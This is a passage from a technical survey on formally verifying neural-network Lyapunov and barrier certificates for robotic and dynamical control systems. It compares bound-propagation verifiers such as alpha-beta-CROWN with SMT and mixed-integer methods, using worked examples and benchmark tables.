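For a smooth function that bends only one way over the interval, one bounding line joins the curve's endpoints and the other is a tangent. Between 0 and 1, for example, sin(z) lies above 0.84z and below 0.88z + 0.04. These lines are never more than 0.08 apart, whereas interval arithmetic gives only the constant bounds 0 and about 0.84. For products of two variables, the bounds are planes instead of lines.

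The program then works backwards from the output. It replaces each node by a linear function of that node's inputs, using the lower line if the node's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. When only the state is left, the result has the form

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b for every x in the box.

The program minimizes the right side over a box by setting each x_i to the lower end of its interval if a_i is positive and to the upper end if a_i is negative. If this minimum is above zero, the program has proved the condition on the whole box.

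The lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so the program computes those first. It works forward from the first layer, treating each neuron's input as the output of a smaller graph and running the same procedure on that graph. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The tanh network from the previous section, g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, shows the benefit. Interval arithmetic needed five evaluations to prove that g is positive between 0 and 1. Write w for 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. The line through the endpoints gives tanh(2w) ≥ 0.964w, and the tangent at w = 1 gives tanh(w) ≤ 0.42w + 0.342. Together they give

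g ≥ 0.964w − 3(0.42w + 0.342) + 1.5 = 0.474 − 0.296w.

The bound's minimum is 0.18, at w = 1, so one evaluation is enough. This agrees with the true minimum to two decimals. A tangent at w = 0.5 would have given a minimum of −0.10, so the program would have had to split the interval.

### The running example

In the running example, x halves at every step and V(x) = |x|. Interval arithmetic on a box from l to u, with l positive, gives V(x) ≥ l and V(x/2) ≤ u/2. The lower bound on F is therefore l − u/2, which is positive only if l > u/2. Repeated halving of the interval from 0.1 to 1 takes nine bounds:

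| Box | Lower bound on F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 1] | −0.4 | split |
| [0.55, 1] | 0.05 | proved |
| [0.1, 0.55] | −0.175 | split |
| [0.325, 0.55] | 0.05 | proved |
| [0.1, 0.325] | −0.0625 | split |
| [0.2125, 0.325] | 0.05 | proved |
| [0.1, 0.2125] | −0.00625 | split |
| [0.15625, 0.2125] | 0.05 | proved |
| [0.1, 0.15625] | 0.022 | proved |

The proof ends with five boxes, and the boxes get smaller towards zero because F does too.

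Linear bounds verify the whole interval from 0.1 to 1 at once. On this interval, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x/2) are active and the other two neurons are inactive, so every relaxation is exact. Backward propagation gives F(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0.05. The interval from −1 to −0.1 needs one more bound.

### What α and β do, and what to split

The box from −1 to 1 is harder, because all four neurons are unstable on it. The lower lines are ReLU(x) ≥ α₁x and ReLU(−x) ≥ −α₂x. The upper lines for ReLU(x/2) and ReLU(−x/2) are x/4 + 1/4 and −x/4 + 1/4. Together they give

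F(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x − 1/2.

The α in the program's name refers to these slopes. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound's minimum over the box as high as possible. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the minimum is −1.5, and with equal slopes it is −0.5. F has a true minimum of 0 at the equilibrium, but no choice of slopes reaches it, so the program has to split the problem.

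Input splitting cuts the box in two. A cut at x = 0 makes all four neurons stable in both halves, and the bounds become x/2 on the right and −x/2 on the left. Both have the correct minimum of 0.

Neuron splitting leaves the box alone and treats the "on" and "off" cases of an unstable neuron as separate problems. Suppose that ReLU(x) and ReLU(x/2) are on and the other two neurons are off. F is then exactly x/2, but the minimum of x/2 over the box is −0.5, at x = −1, where ReLU(x) could not be on. The β in the program's name refers to numbers that correct this. In this case x ≥ 0, so for any β ≥ 0,

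x/2 ≥ x/2 − βx.

With β = 1/2, the right side is 0 everywhere, and the bound rises from −0.5 to the true minimum of 0. The variable β is a Lagrange multiplier, and each split neuron has its own. The program optimises these multipliers together with the slopes.

Splitting k unstable neurons produces up to 2^k cases, regardless of how many inputs the network has. The number of cases from splitting inputs depends on how finely the program must cut each axis of the state space. α,β-CROWN usually splits neurons in image classifiers, because these may have thousands of inputs. Li and colleagues recommend splitting inputs for control problems, which have few state variables. One input cut can stabilise many neurons, as in the example.

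The program also has to choose which axis to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Cutting the axis with the largest |a_i| times side length usually works better, because that variable contributes most to the spread of the linear bound. If the coefficients are 0.1 and 5 and the sides are 2 and 0.5, the products are 0.2 and 2.5, so the program cuts the shorter side.

GPUs suit this method because every box goes through the same matrix multiplications. The program stacks the boxes into one large array, computes bounds for all of them at once, discards the proved ones and splits the rest. An SMT solver is much harder to run this way, since its next step depends on the contradiction it has just found.

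### Controllers that see only part of the state

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN to verify discrete-time controllers, including some that read sensors instead of the full state. Such a controller needs an observer, here another neural network, to estimate the state from the readings. The verifier has to consider every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables, from two to four for a pendulum whose controller sees only the angle.

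The work also introduced the condition described earlier, which requires V to decrease only where it is below a threshold ρ. In this work's version, V must also fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, then certified the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues show that this can certify a smaller region, using a two-variable system in which both variables shrink by 10% per step. With V = x₁² + x₂² on a square of side 2, the earlier methods certify only the inscribed circle, 79% of the area, while the new condition certifies the entire square.

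The change mattered more for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The old condition required a decrease even at states from which the controller cannot recover the drone. A gradient search could therefore always find violations during training, so verification could not succeed.

The table gives the number of neurons in each layer and the verification times:

| System | State variables | Lyapunov function | Controller | Observer | Time |
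|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | quadratic | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 8, 8 | none | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 h |

For the first pendulum, F contains V twice and the controller once, for a total of 112 neurons. This exceeds the limit of about 100 neurons that Dawson and colleagues gave two years earlier. The quadrotors have far fewer neurons but took much longer, which suggests that state dimension was the main obstacle. The quadrotors' Lyapunov functions are quadratic, so only the controllers and the observer are networks. The largest verified system with a neural Lyapunov function in this work was a four-variable pendulum with a stronger motor.

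During training, Yang and colleagues found counterexamples with a gradient search on the GPU and penalized large weights to keep the networks' Lipschitz constants down. They ran α,β-CROWN only after training, several times, to find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeded. They also modified it to split boxes at the equilibrium, where the margin is smallest.

To compare the verifiers separately from training, both were run on candidates from DITL, an earlier method that relies on mixed-integer programming. On the pendulum, the mixed-integer solver took 7.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 11.3, most of it startup time. On a four-variable model of a cart balancing a pole (cart-pole), α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the solver took 448. On a six-variable model of a vertical take-off aircraft (PVTOL), α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds and the solver took 1,935.

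The aircraft comparison also exposed a mistake in DITL's code. It was meant to exclude only states where all six variables are within 0.1 of zero, but it excluded every state where any one of them is. On a box where each variable ranges from −1 to 1, this leaves 47% of the volume unchecked. With the correct region, DITL's training no longer succeeded. A sound verifier could not have caught this error, because it proves the condition only on the region the code passes to it.

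### Training on the bound itself

The verifier proves a box when the error in its bound on F is smaller than the margin of F. Counterexample training pushes F above zero at individual states but doesn't reduce this error. Two candidates can therefore satisfy the condition equally well but need very different numbers of boxes.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on the bound instead. Linear bound propagation is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the bound and adjust the weights to improve it. Researchers had already done this for image classifiers, where each bound covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image. But a Lyapunov condition has to hold over a whole region of states, and a single bound over that region would be far too loose to learn from.

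Their method, CT-BaB, therefore makes branch-and-bound part of the training:

1. Cut the region into a coarse grid of boxes, which serve as the training examples.
2. Compute a certified bound on the violation in each box, and adjust the weights to reduce those that are not yet low enough for a proof.
3. After each pass through the data, cut every unproved box in two. The program tries each axis and keeps the cut with the lowest loss.
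4. When training ends, give the final boxes to α,β-CROWN as its starting point.

The loss has two more terms. One penalises violations that a gradient search finds, which quickly removes obvious counterexamples. The other encourages a large certified region, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere.

The next table compares Yang and colleagues' counterexample-trained controllers with CT-BaB's. Region sizes are volumes in state space, and the last column gives the number of boxes that α,β-CROWN processed for CT-BaB after training.

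| System | State variables | Counterexample training: time, region | CT-BaB: time, region | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 12 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s, 6.3 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 134,187 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no result | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 17,940 |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | no result | 16 s, 47 | 41 million |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 154 million |
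| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 billion |

Shi and colleagues kept the network sizes from the earlier work, so the improvement does not come from smaller networks. Part of it comes from reusing the training boxes. Without them, verifying the six-variable quadrotor took 144 seconds instead of 49, still far less than 1.1 hours, and verification of the lidar quadrotor had not finished after 12 hours.

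On a GPU, α,β-CROWN processed 154 million boxes in 49 seconds, or about three million per second. The rate was about one million per second for the lidar quadrotor, whose computation graph also contains an observer and a sensor model.

Gains in high dimensions look larger when measured by volume. The certified region for the lidar quadrotor has 164 times the volume it had before, but it is about 1.9 times as wide along each of its eight axes. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues set out to verify, and that box is small, since the drone's height varies by at most 10 centimetres either way.

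The method also moves work from verification to training. Training for the lidar quadrotor took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the six-variable quadrotor, total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. At the end of training, the bounds verified at least 94% of the boxes in every system. The remaining 6% for the lidar quadrotor accounted for the 2.7 billion boxes in the table.

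### Larger regions in continuous time

Both of these works fix the box in advance, and a bad choice limits what they can certify. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let the box grow during training. They start from a small box, simulate trajectories from states that currently seem stable, and enlarge the box to include the farthest states the converging trajectories visit. For a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line), the box grew from 1 to 27.6 in position and from 1 to 9.6 in velocity.

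Random sampling is ineffective in a large box. For their cart-pole, the final stable region fills less than 1% of the box, so nearly all random samples land outside it. Their training therefore uses Zubov's equation, as LyZNet does, so that V approaches 1 at the edge of the stable region. A gradient search collects one batch of states where the current V is below a threshold near 1 and another where V is as close to 1 as possible, so the training data always include states on both sides of the estimated boundary. Once the controller works on almost all simulated trajectories, a round of counterexample training removes the remaining violations.

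The systems run in continuous time, so the verifier has to bound the gradient of V as well as V itself. It must also find thresholds c₁ and c₂ between which V provably decreases. Earlier tools restarted the proof for each new pair of thresholds. In Li and colleagues' version, α,β-CROWN searches the worst unproved box for a counterexample and moves the nearer threshold just far enough to exclude it. This only shrinks the set of states to check, so boxes already proved stay proved.

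Their tests allow a direct comparison between α,β-CROWN and dReal in continuous time:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path, strong steering | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |

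For two variables, α,β-CROWN is 30 to 10,000 times faster. Going from two variables to four raises its time from about 4 seconds to 21 hours. The cart-pole in the CT-BaB table took 2.7 seconds, but that system is in discrete time, with a quadratic V and a box of about 1/3,000 the volume.

Li and colleagues certified a cart-pole region with a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 when they ran CT-BaB on the same system. Their training also succeeded in all five runs on each of the seven systems with complete proofs. CT-BaB succeeded in every run on only one of the seven, and in one run out of five on the cart-pole.

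The results for six variables have no complete proofs. The region reported for the planar quadrotor is about 150,000 times larger than the previous best, or roughly seven times as wide along each axis, but the evidence for it is a gradient search that found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved only that trajectories starting where V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set, not that the drone reaches the equilibrium. That proof required checking the states with V between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours.

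For a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer gradient searches still found counterexamples, so V is not a certificate. But more than a million simulated trajectories from the same region all converged.

In an ablation on the four-variable cart-pole, every run that combined both training stages with the new sampling produced a verified controller. Counterexample training alone and the two-stage method with random samples produced none. The first stage alone produced controllers whose simulated trajectories all converged, but none passed verification.

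Li and colleagues also found two weaknesses in earlier guarantees. Yang and colleagues' proofs leave out a small rectangle around the equilibrium and guarantee nothing about behaviour inside it. Excluding a level set of V instead at least ensures that trajectories entering it stay there, and in their examples the excluded set is less than 0.1% of the certified region. Chang and colleagues' vehicle must keep steering to follow its curved path, but the published code forces the steering to zero at the target state. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the stability guarantee is invalid.

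### Lyapunov problems in the verification competition

Most of these measurements come from the developers of α,β-CROWN or their collaborators. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) offers a more independent comparison, because the organisers run every tool themselves on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. The ranking covers all kinds of networks, though, and most of the benchmarks do not involve control.

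LSNC-ReLU, one of two benchmarks that concern certificates, was proposed by the α,β-CROWN team and requires a proof that V decreases for a planar quadrotor with six inputs. Its networks were trained with CT-BaB and have 275 parameters. Each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two values. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so that the benchmark also works with tools that don't support sines. A proof therefore applies to the network model, and applies to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them.

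The other benchmark, cersyve, contains certificates for control systems with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. It was in the regular track, which was for benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include. LSNC-ReLU was in the extended track, so fewer than half had voted for it. ACT, which placed tenth, entered cersyve but not LSNC-ReLU.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 500,000 times as many as LSNC-ReLU. But parameter count predicts difficulty poorly, because the image problems cover only small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, while a Lyapunov problem covers a whole region of states.

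The 2026 rules also address rounding errors, which affect certificates with small margins. Verification algorithms generally assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a state very close to the limit can be a counterexample in one program and satisfy the condition in another. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If the output breaks the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Near an equilibrium, true margins can easily be smaller than this tolerance.

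### Why larger networks and more variables still defeat it

Each unstable neuron adds its own error to the bound, even where the neurons' outputs cancel. For example, adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) to a network's output doesn't change the function, but for x between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bound on this difference is −0.5. A hundred such pairs therefore lower the bound by 50. One cut at x = 0 would remove this error, because all the added neurons switch there. In a trained network, neurons switch at different places, and a cut that stabilises some of them leaves others unstable.

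Depth adds to the problem, as it does with interval arithmetic, because each neuron's input range comes from bounds on the layers before it. If those bounds are loose, the range is too wide, and a neuron that is always on may appear unstable. For an unstable neuron, the upper line's error at zero is −lu/(u − l), which doubles when the range doubles. In Yang and colleagues' pendulum, the branch through the controller and the second copy of V has seven layers of neurons, plus the sine in the dynamics.

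Smaller boxes reduce all these errors. For smooth functions, halving the range reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter, whereas the error of interval arithmetic only halves. The error from an unstable ReLU shrinks more slowly, then disappears once a cut makes the ReLU stable. With two state variables, α,β-CROWN can usually make enough cuts to compensate for a moderately large network.

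Extra state variables are harder to compensate for. In the CT-BaB results, α,β-CROWN processed fewer than 80,000 boxes for each two-variable system, up to 134,000 for four variables, up to 154 million for six and 2.7 billion for eight. The systems also differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of dimension, but the networks did not grow enough to explain the increase. A GPU that handles a thousand times as many boxes allows only about ten more rounds of cuts, which is one cut per axis in ten dimensions.

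Shi and colleagues suggest scaling to higher dimensions by splitting neurons as well as inputs during training. The number of cases would then depend less on the state dimension and more on the number of unstable neurons, which training on certified bounds can help keep low.

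## Barrier functions in continuous time, where the network's gradient must be bounded

A discrete-time condition compares a certificate's values at two states, so the verifier only has to bound outputs of the network. Continuous time has no next state, and the condition limits the rate at which the certificate changes. For a barrier function h, the chain rule gives this rate as

∇h(x)·f(x) = (∂h/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂h/∂xₙ) fₙ(x).

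Each term multiplies a slope of the network by one component of the dynamics, and both factors vary with the state.

Even tight bounds on h do not limit its slope. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a network changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10, which can reverse the sign of the rate. If the verifier instead estimates the rate from two outputs 0.01 seconds apart, each known to within 0.001, the estimate can still be wrong by 0.2. The verifier therefore has to bound the gradient directly, and then its product with the dynamics.

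### When the controller is not fixed

Much of the work on this problem concerns control barrier functions, which leave the controller open. The system is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is an input with fixed limits, such as the force of a motor, and f now describes the motion without any input. The condition is

∇h(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇h(x)·g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

In other words, at every state in the safe set, at least one permitted input stops h from falling too fast. An engineer can then put a safety filter behind any controller. The filter replaces the input the controller chooses with the nearest permitted input that satisfies the inequality.

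In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) put such a filter on a simulated robot learning to drive around an obstacle. Several training runs without the filter ended in collisions, and none did with it, but the filtered robot settled at a lower reward. The guarantee assumes the filter acts continuously, but a real filter updates at intervals.

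### Two earlier schemes

To verify a candidate, Wang and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and compute intervals for h, its gradient and the dynamics over each box. They then take the worst combination of values from the three intervals and split the box if the result is negative. The condition is linear in u, so the best input is easy to find at a corner of the permitted range. The method is sound as long as the intervals are. They suggest bounding the dynamics with either Taylor expansions or sampling, but sampling would not give a sound interval.

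Bounding the gradient and the dynamics with separate intervals ignores the fact that both depend on the same x. Suppose that for x between 0 and 1, one component of the network's gradient is p = 1 + x and the matching component of the dynamics is q = 2 − x. Both lie between 1 and 2, so the intervals give a lower bound of 1 on the product. But p is 1 only at x = 0, where q is 2, and the product never falls below 2.

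Wang and colleagues' learner-verifier loop took 1,214 seconds to produce a verified barrier function for an inverted pendulum, using a network with a single layer of 36 tanh neurons. The same loop with an SMT solver stopped without finding one after 5,312 seconds. Individual checks took about the same time (16 and 15 seconds), but the box method returned far more counterexamples per check, at 0.004 seconds each instead of 1.34. These "counterexamples" are the centres of boxes on which the verifier could not prove the condition, so some of them may satisfy it. Wang and colleagues note that their method's time and memory use still grows exponentially with the state dimension.

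Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, kept more of the connection between the gradient and the dynamics, but only for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron's slope is either 0 or 1, which makes the gradient simple enough to carry linear bounds through its product with the dynamics. Compared with interval methods, this raised the share of boxes verified by 20% and took less time overall.

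Hu and colleagues also check only the boxes that cover the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. A trajectory must cross this boundary to leave the set, and an n-dimensional grid with N cells per axis has roughly Nⁿ⁻¹ boundary cells, compared with Nⁿ cells in total. Checking only the boundary is valid only if the gradient of h is non-zero there. For example, if h = x³ and dx/dt = −1, the rate of change of h at x = 0 is zero, which satisfies the condition, but the state still crosses the boundary. Wang and colleagues state this requirement and argue that a trained tanh network will almost never violate it.

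### Linear bounds on the gradient

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to the gradients of tanh, sigmoid and ReLU networks. The method produces a single linear function that lies below the whole barrier condition on a region.

It starts with the slope of each neuron. The slope of tanh(y) is 1 − tanh²(y), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 when y = 0. Ordinary bound propagation gives the range of y, and the program then encloses the curve over that range between two parallel lines. For y between 0 and 1, the slope lies between roughly 1 − 0.58y and 1.09 − 0.58y. These lines are only 0.09 apart, while the neuron's slope falls from 1 to 0.42.

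The program then combines the layers. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its outputs' derivatives with respect to its inputs, and it equals the layer's weights multiplied by the neurons' slopes. The gradient of h is the product of all the layers' Jacobians. In a tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, each component of the gradient is a weighted sum of 4,096 products, each of a first-layer slope and a second-layer slope. The program multiplies the Jacobians one at a time from the last layer to the first, so it can add up the second layer's contributions before multiplying them by the first layer's slopes.

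The difficulty is that the product of two linear functions is quadratic. McCormick relaxation, a technique from 1976, replaces it with linear bounds. If p lies between p_L and p_U, and q between q_L and q_U, then p − p_L and q − q_L are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out (p − p_L)(q − q_L) ≥ 0 gives

pq ≥ q_L p + p_L q − p_L q_L.

The upper endpoints give a second lower bound in the same way, pq ≥ q_U p + p_U q − p_U q_U, and pairing the upper endpoint of one variable with the lower endpoint of the other gives two upper bounds.

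For p = 1 + x and q = 2 − x, the first inequality becomes

pq ≥ (1 + x) + (2 − x) − 1 = 2.

The x cancels, and the bound equals the true minimum. If the remaining terms of the barrier condition add up to −1.5, separate intervals give a lower bound of −0.5, so the verifier has to split the region. McCormick relaxation gives 0.5, so the region needs no further splitting.

The bound has an error of (p − p_L)(q − q_L), which can be as large as the product of the ranges of p and q. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, and Vertovec and colleagues always weight the two equally. α,β-CROWN uses the same inequalities. According to Li and colleagues, it adds the chain-rule operations to the computation graph as extra nodes, then bounds the gradient like any other output.

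### The dynamics and the input

The dynamics need linear bounds too. The program gets them from a Taylor expansion, replacing each component of f and g with its tangent at the centre of the region plus an error term based on the second derivatives. For sin(x) with x within 0.1 of 0.5, the tangent is 0.479 + 0.878(x − 0.5), and the error is at most 0.003. The second derivatives must exist, and the program must be able to bound them. If no formula for the dynamics is available, Vertovec and colleagues suggest using a Lipschitz constant, or ordinary bound propagation if the dynamics are a neural network.

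A second round of McCormick relaxation bounds the product of the gradient and the dynamics. Each component of the input u is multiplied by a coefficient from ∇h(x)·g(x) in the rate of change of h, so its best value is one of its two extremes. If a motor can push with up to 10 newtons either way and the coefficient lies between 0.2 and 0.5 on the region, pushing with +10 adds at least 2 to the rate of change of h. For a negative extreme, the worst case comes from the coefficient's upper bound instead of its lower bound. If the coefficient changes sign inside the region, neither extreme is best everywhere, and the bound is loose until the program has split the region.

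### Triangles instead of boxes

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices rather than boxes. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and in n dimensions a shape with n + 1 corners. A linear function reaches its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so the program only has to evaluate the function at the n + 1 corners.

For each simplex, the program goes through these steps:

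1. In the unsafe part of the state space, it tries to prove that h is negative.
2. In the safe part, it tries to prove that h is negative or that the linear lower bound on the condition is at least zero.
3. If that fails, it uses the opposite bounds to look for a state that certainly violates the condition. Such a state refutes the candidate.
4. If neither attempt succeeds, it cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and tries again with both halves.

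The barrier condition usually depends on several state variables at once, so Vertovec and colleagues expected cuts parallel to the axes to work poorly. They instead used simplices, whose edges can run diagonally. They did not test the same bounds on boxes, so their results do not show how much the simplices helped.

In a plot of one benchmark, the mesh is finest where h or the left side of the condition is close to zero, and coarse elsewhere. A GPU computes bounds for many simplices at once, as in α,β-CROWN.

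### The comparison with dReal

Vertovec and colleagues ran their program and dReal on identically trained tanh networks. The program verified all six candidates completely:

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
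| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not run |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not run |

Barrier 2 has exponential and sine terms in its dynamics, while Barrier 3 has a cubic term and two obstacles, one of them L-shaped. Barrier 4 models an aircraft that has to avoid an obstacle. Darboux is a polynomial system for which a traditional optimisation method reportedly finds no polynomial barrier function below degree 6. Only 2D-Control and Cart-Pole have a free input.

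Linear bounds were about 380 and 310 times faster than dReal on the two benchmarks that dReal finished. Part of the gain comes from the graphics processor, a modest GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory. The networks are much larger than those in most earlier SMT work.

### Network size and the difficulty of the system

The Darboux network has about 66,000 weights and constants, roughly 15 times as many as the Cart-Pole network, but Cart-Pole took 15 times as long to verify. The program spent about 16 milliseconds on each Darboux region and 0.7 milliseconds on each Cart-Pole region, so each region took about 22 times as long with the larger network. Cart-Pole took longer overall because it needed 331 times as many regions.

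This suggests that a larger network mainly makes each region slower to check, while a harder system multiplies the number of regions. The four benchmarks whose networks have two layers of 64 neurons fit this pattern. The program examined at most 3,554 regions for systems with two state variables, 25,446 with three and 3 million with four. If each additional variable multiplied the count by a hundred, a six-variable system would need 30 billion regions, or about eight months on the same computer. This forecast is weak, though, because the factor of a hundred comes only from the step from three variables to four.

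Vertovec and colleagues report only one network per benchmark. Without a small network for Darboux or a large one for Cart-Pole, we cannot tell how many of the 9,142 regions are due to the size of the network, because the two benchmarks also differ in their dynamics, state dimension, domain and inputs, and probably in how large a margin training left. Larger networks could well need more regions, because the errors from the McCormick relaxations add up across neurons. But Barrier 3 needed 2.5 times as many regions as Barrier 2, even though the two have the same state dimension and network shape.

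The Cart-Pole proof also has a gap. The safe set limits only the cart's position, to within 2 metres of the centre. The program checks a box of states in which the pole leans by at most 30 degrees, but the formula does not require h to be negative at that limit. If h is positive there, the pole can tip past 30 degrees into states that the program never checked, where the guarantee no longer applies. Closing this gap would take an extra condition on the faces of the box.

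### Exact slopes and a six-variable test

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose LightCROWN, a simpler way to bound the gradient, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*. LightCROWN uses the exact range of each neuron's slope instead of linear bounds on that slope. For tanh, the slope on an interval is largest at the point nearest zero and smallest at the point furthest from zero, so two evaluations are enough to find the range.

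They compared it with Wang and colleagues' scheme and with a baseline that uses general linear relaxations. The next table gives the share of boundary boxes that each method verified, for networks trained on worst-case disturbances of the state and with α = 0:

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Wang and colleagues | Linear baseline | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
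| Dubins car | 3 | 64 | 75.7% | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8 | 42.1% | 37.5% | 92.8% |

The improvement for the quadrotor is large, and the time also fell, from about 1,500 seconds to 903. But no method verified every box for any of the three systems, so the results don't prove any of them safe. The algorithm labels a candidate "unsafe" when a box still fails after the maximum number of splits, although "unknown" would be correct.

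Raising α to 0.5 cut LightCROWN's share for the quadrotor from 92.8% to 44.7%. On the boundary αh is zero, so the true condition there is the same for every α. But the boxes also cover states beyond the boundary, where h has the wrong sign and a larger α makes the condition stricter. The boxes are thick because the grid has only six cells per axis. A finer grid would help, but in six dimensions it would have far more cells.

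The coarse grid may also miss parts of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues keep a cell only if h is positive at some corners and negative at others. This works if h changes steadily across each cell, which they assume. If the boundary enters and exits a cell through the same face, h can have the same sign at every corner, and the program then discards the cell unchecked. Vertovec and colleagues avoid this risk by bounding h over every region of the domain.

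Zhang and colleagues say that their bounds on the slopes are never looser than those of the original method. Yet with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN verified 47.9% of the boxes for the car, while the linear baseline verified 50.5%, so LightCROWN's bounds on the full condition must sometimes be looser. One possible explanation is that an exact range discards how the slope depends on the state. For y between 0 and 1, the exact range is 0.42 to 1. Its top is below the upper line's maximum of 1.09, but it leaves an uncertainty of 0.58 at every y, compared with 0.09 between the two lines.

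## ReLU certificates checked one linear piece at a time

Bounding the gradient is much easier for a ReLU network because the gradient is constant within each activation region. A verifier that handles each region separately needs no bounds on the certificate network, but its running time depends on the number of regions.

### How ReLU neurons divide the state space

A neuron in the first layer switches where its input w·x + b is zero. These points form a line when there are two state variables, a plane when there are three, and an (n − 1)-dimensional hyperplane when there are n. Three lines cut the plane into seven regions if no two are parallel and they do not all meet at one point. More generally, m hyperplanes in general position create about mⁿ/n! regions when m is much larger than n, and 2ᵐ regions when m is at most n.

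The input to a second-layer neuron is affine within each first-layer region, so the surface where the neuron switches is flat there. The surface can bend where it meets a first-layer hyperplane, and it may cut some regions and miss others. Later layers subdivide the regions in the same way. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that every activation region is convex, however deep the network.

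A network can have many more activation regions than affine pieces. In the n-variable version of the running example, V is the largest of the |x_i| and has 2n affine pieces. The network computes V using the signs of the n variables and n − 1 comparisons between them. Every combination of signs and comparison results occurs for some input, so there are 2²ⁿ⁻¹ activation regions. Two variables give four pieces and eight regions, while ten give 20 pieces and 524,288 regions.

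### Mixed-integer programs

Mixed-integer programming searches the on-off patterns without listing them all. *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2020) used it to compute the largest violation of the Lyapunov conditions. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to discrete-time systems in which the dynamics, the controller and V are all networks.

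A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear function under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a ReLU neuron with input y between l < 0 and u > 0, the encoding adds a variable β that must be 0 or 1, and requires the output w to satisfy

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ uβ, w ≤ y − l(1 − β).

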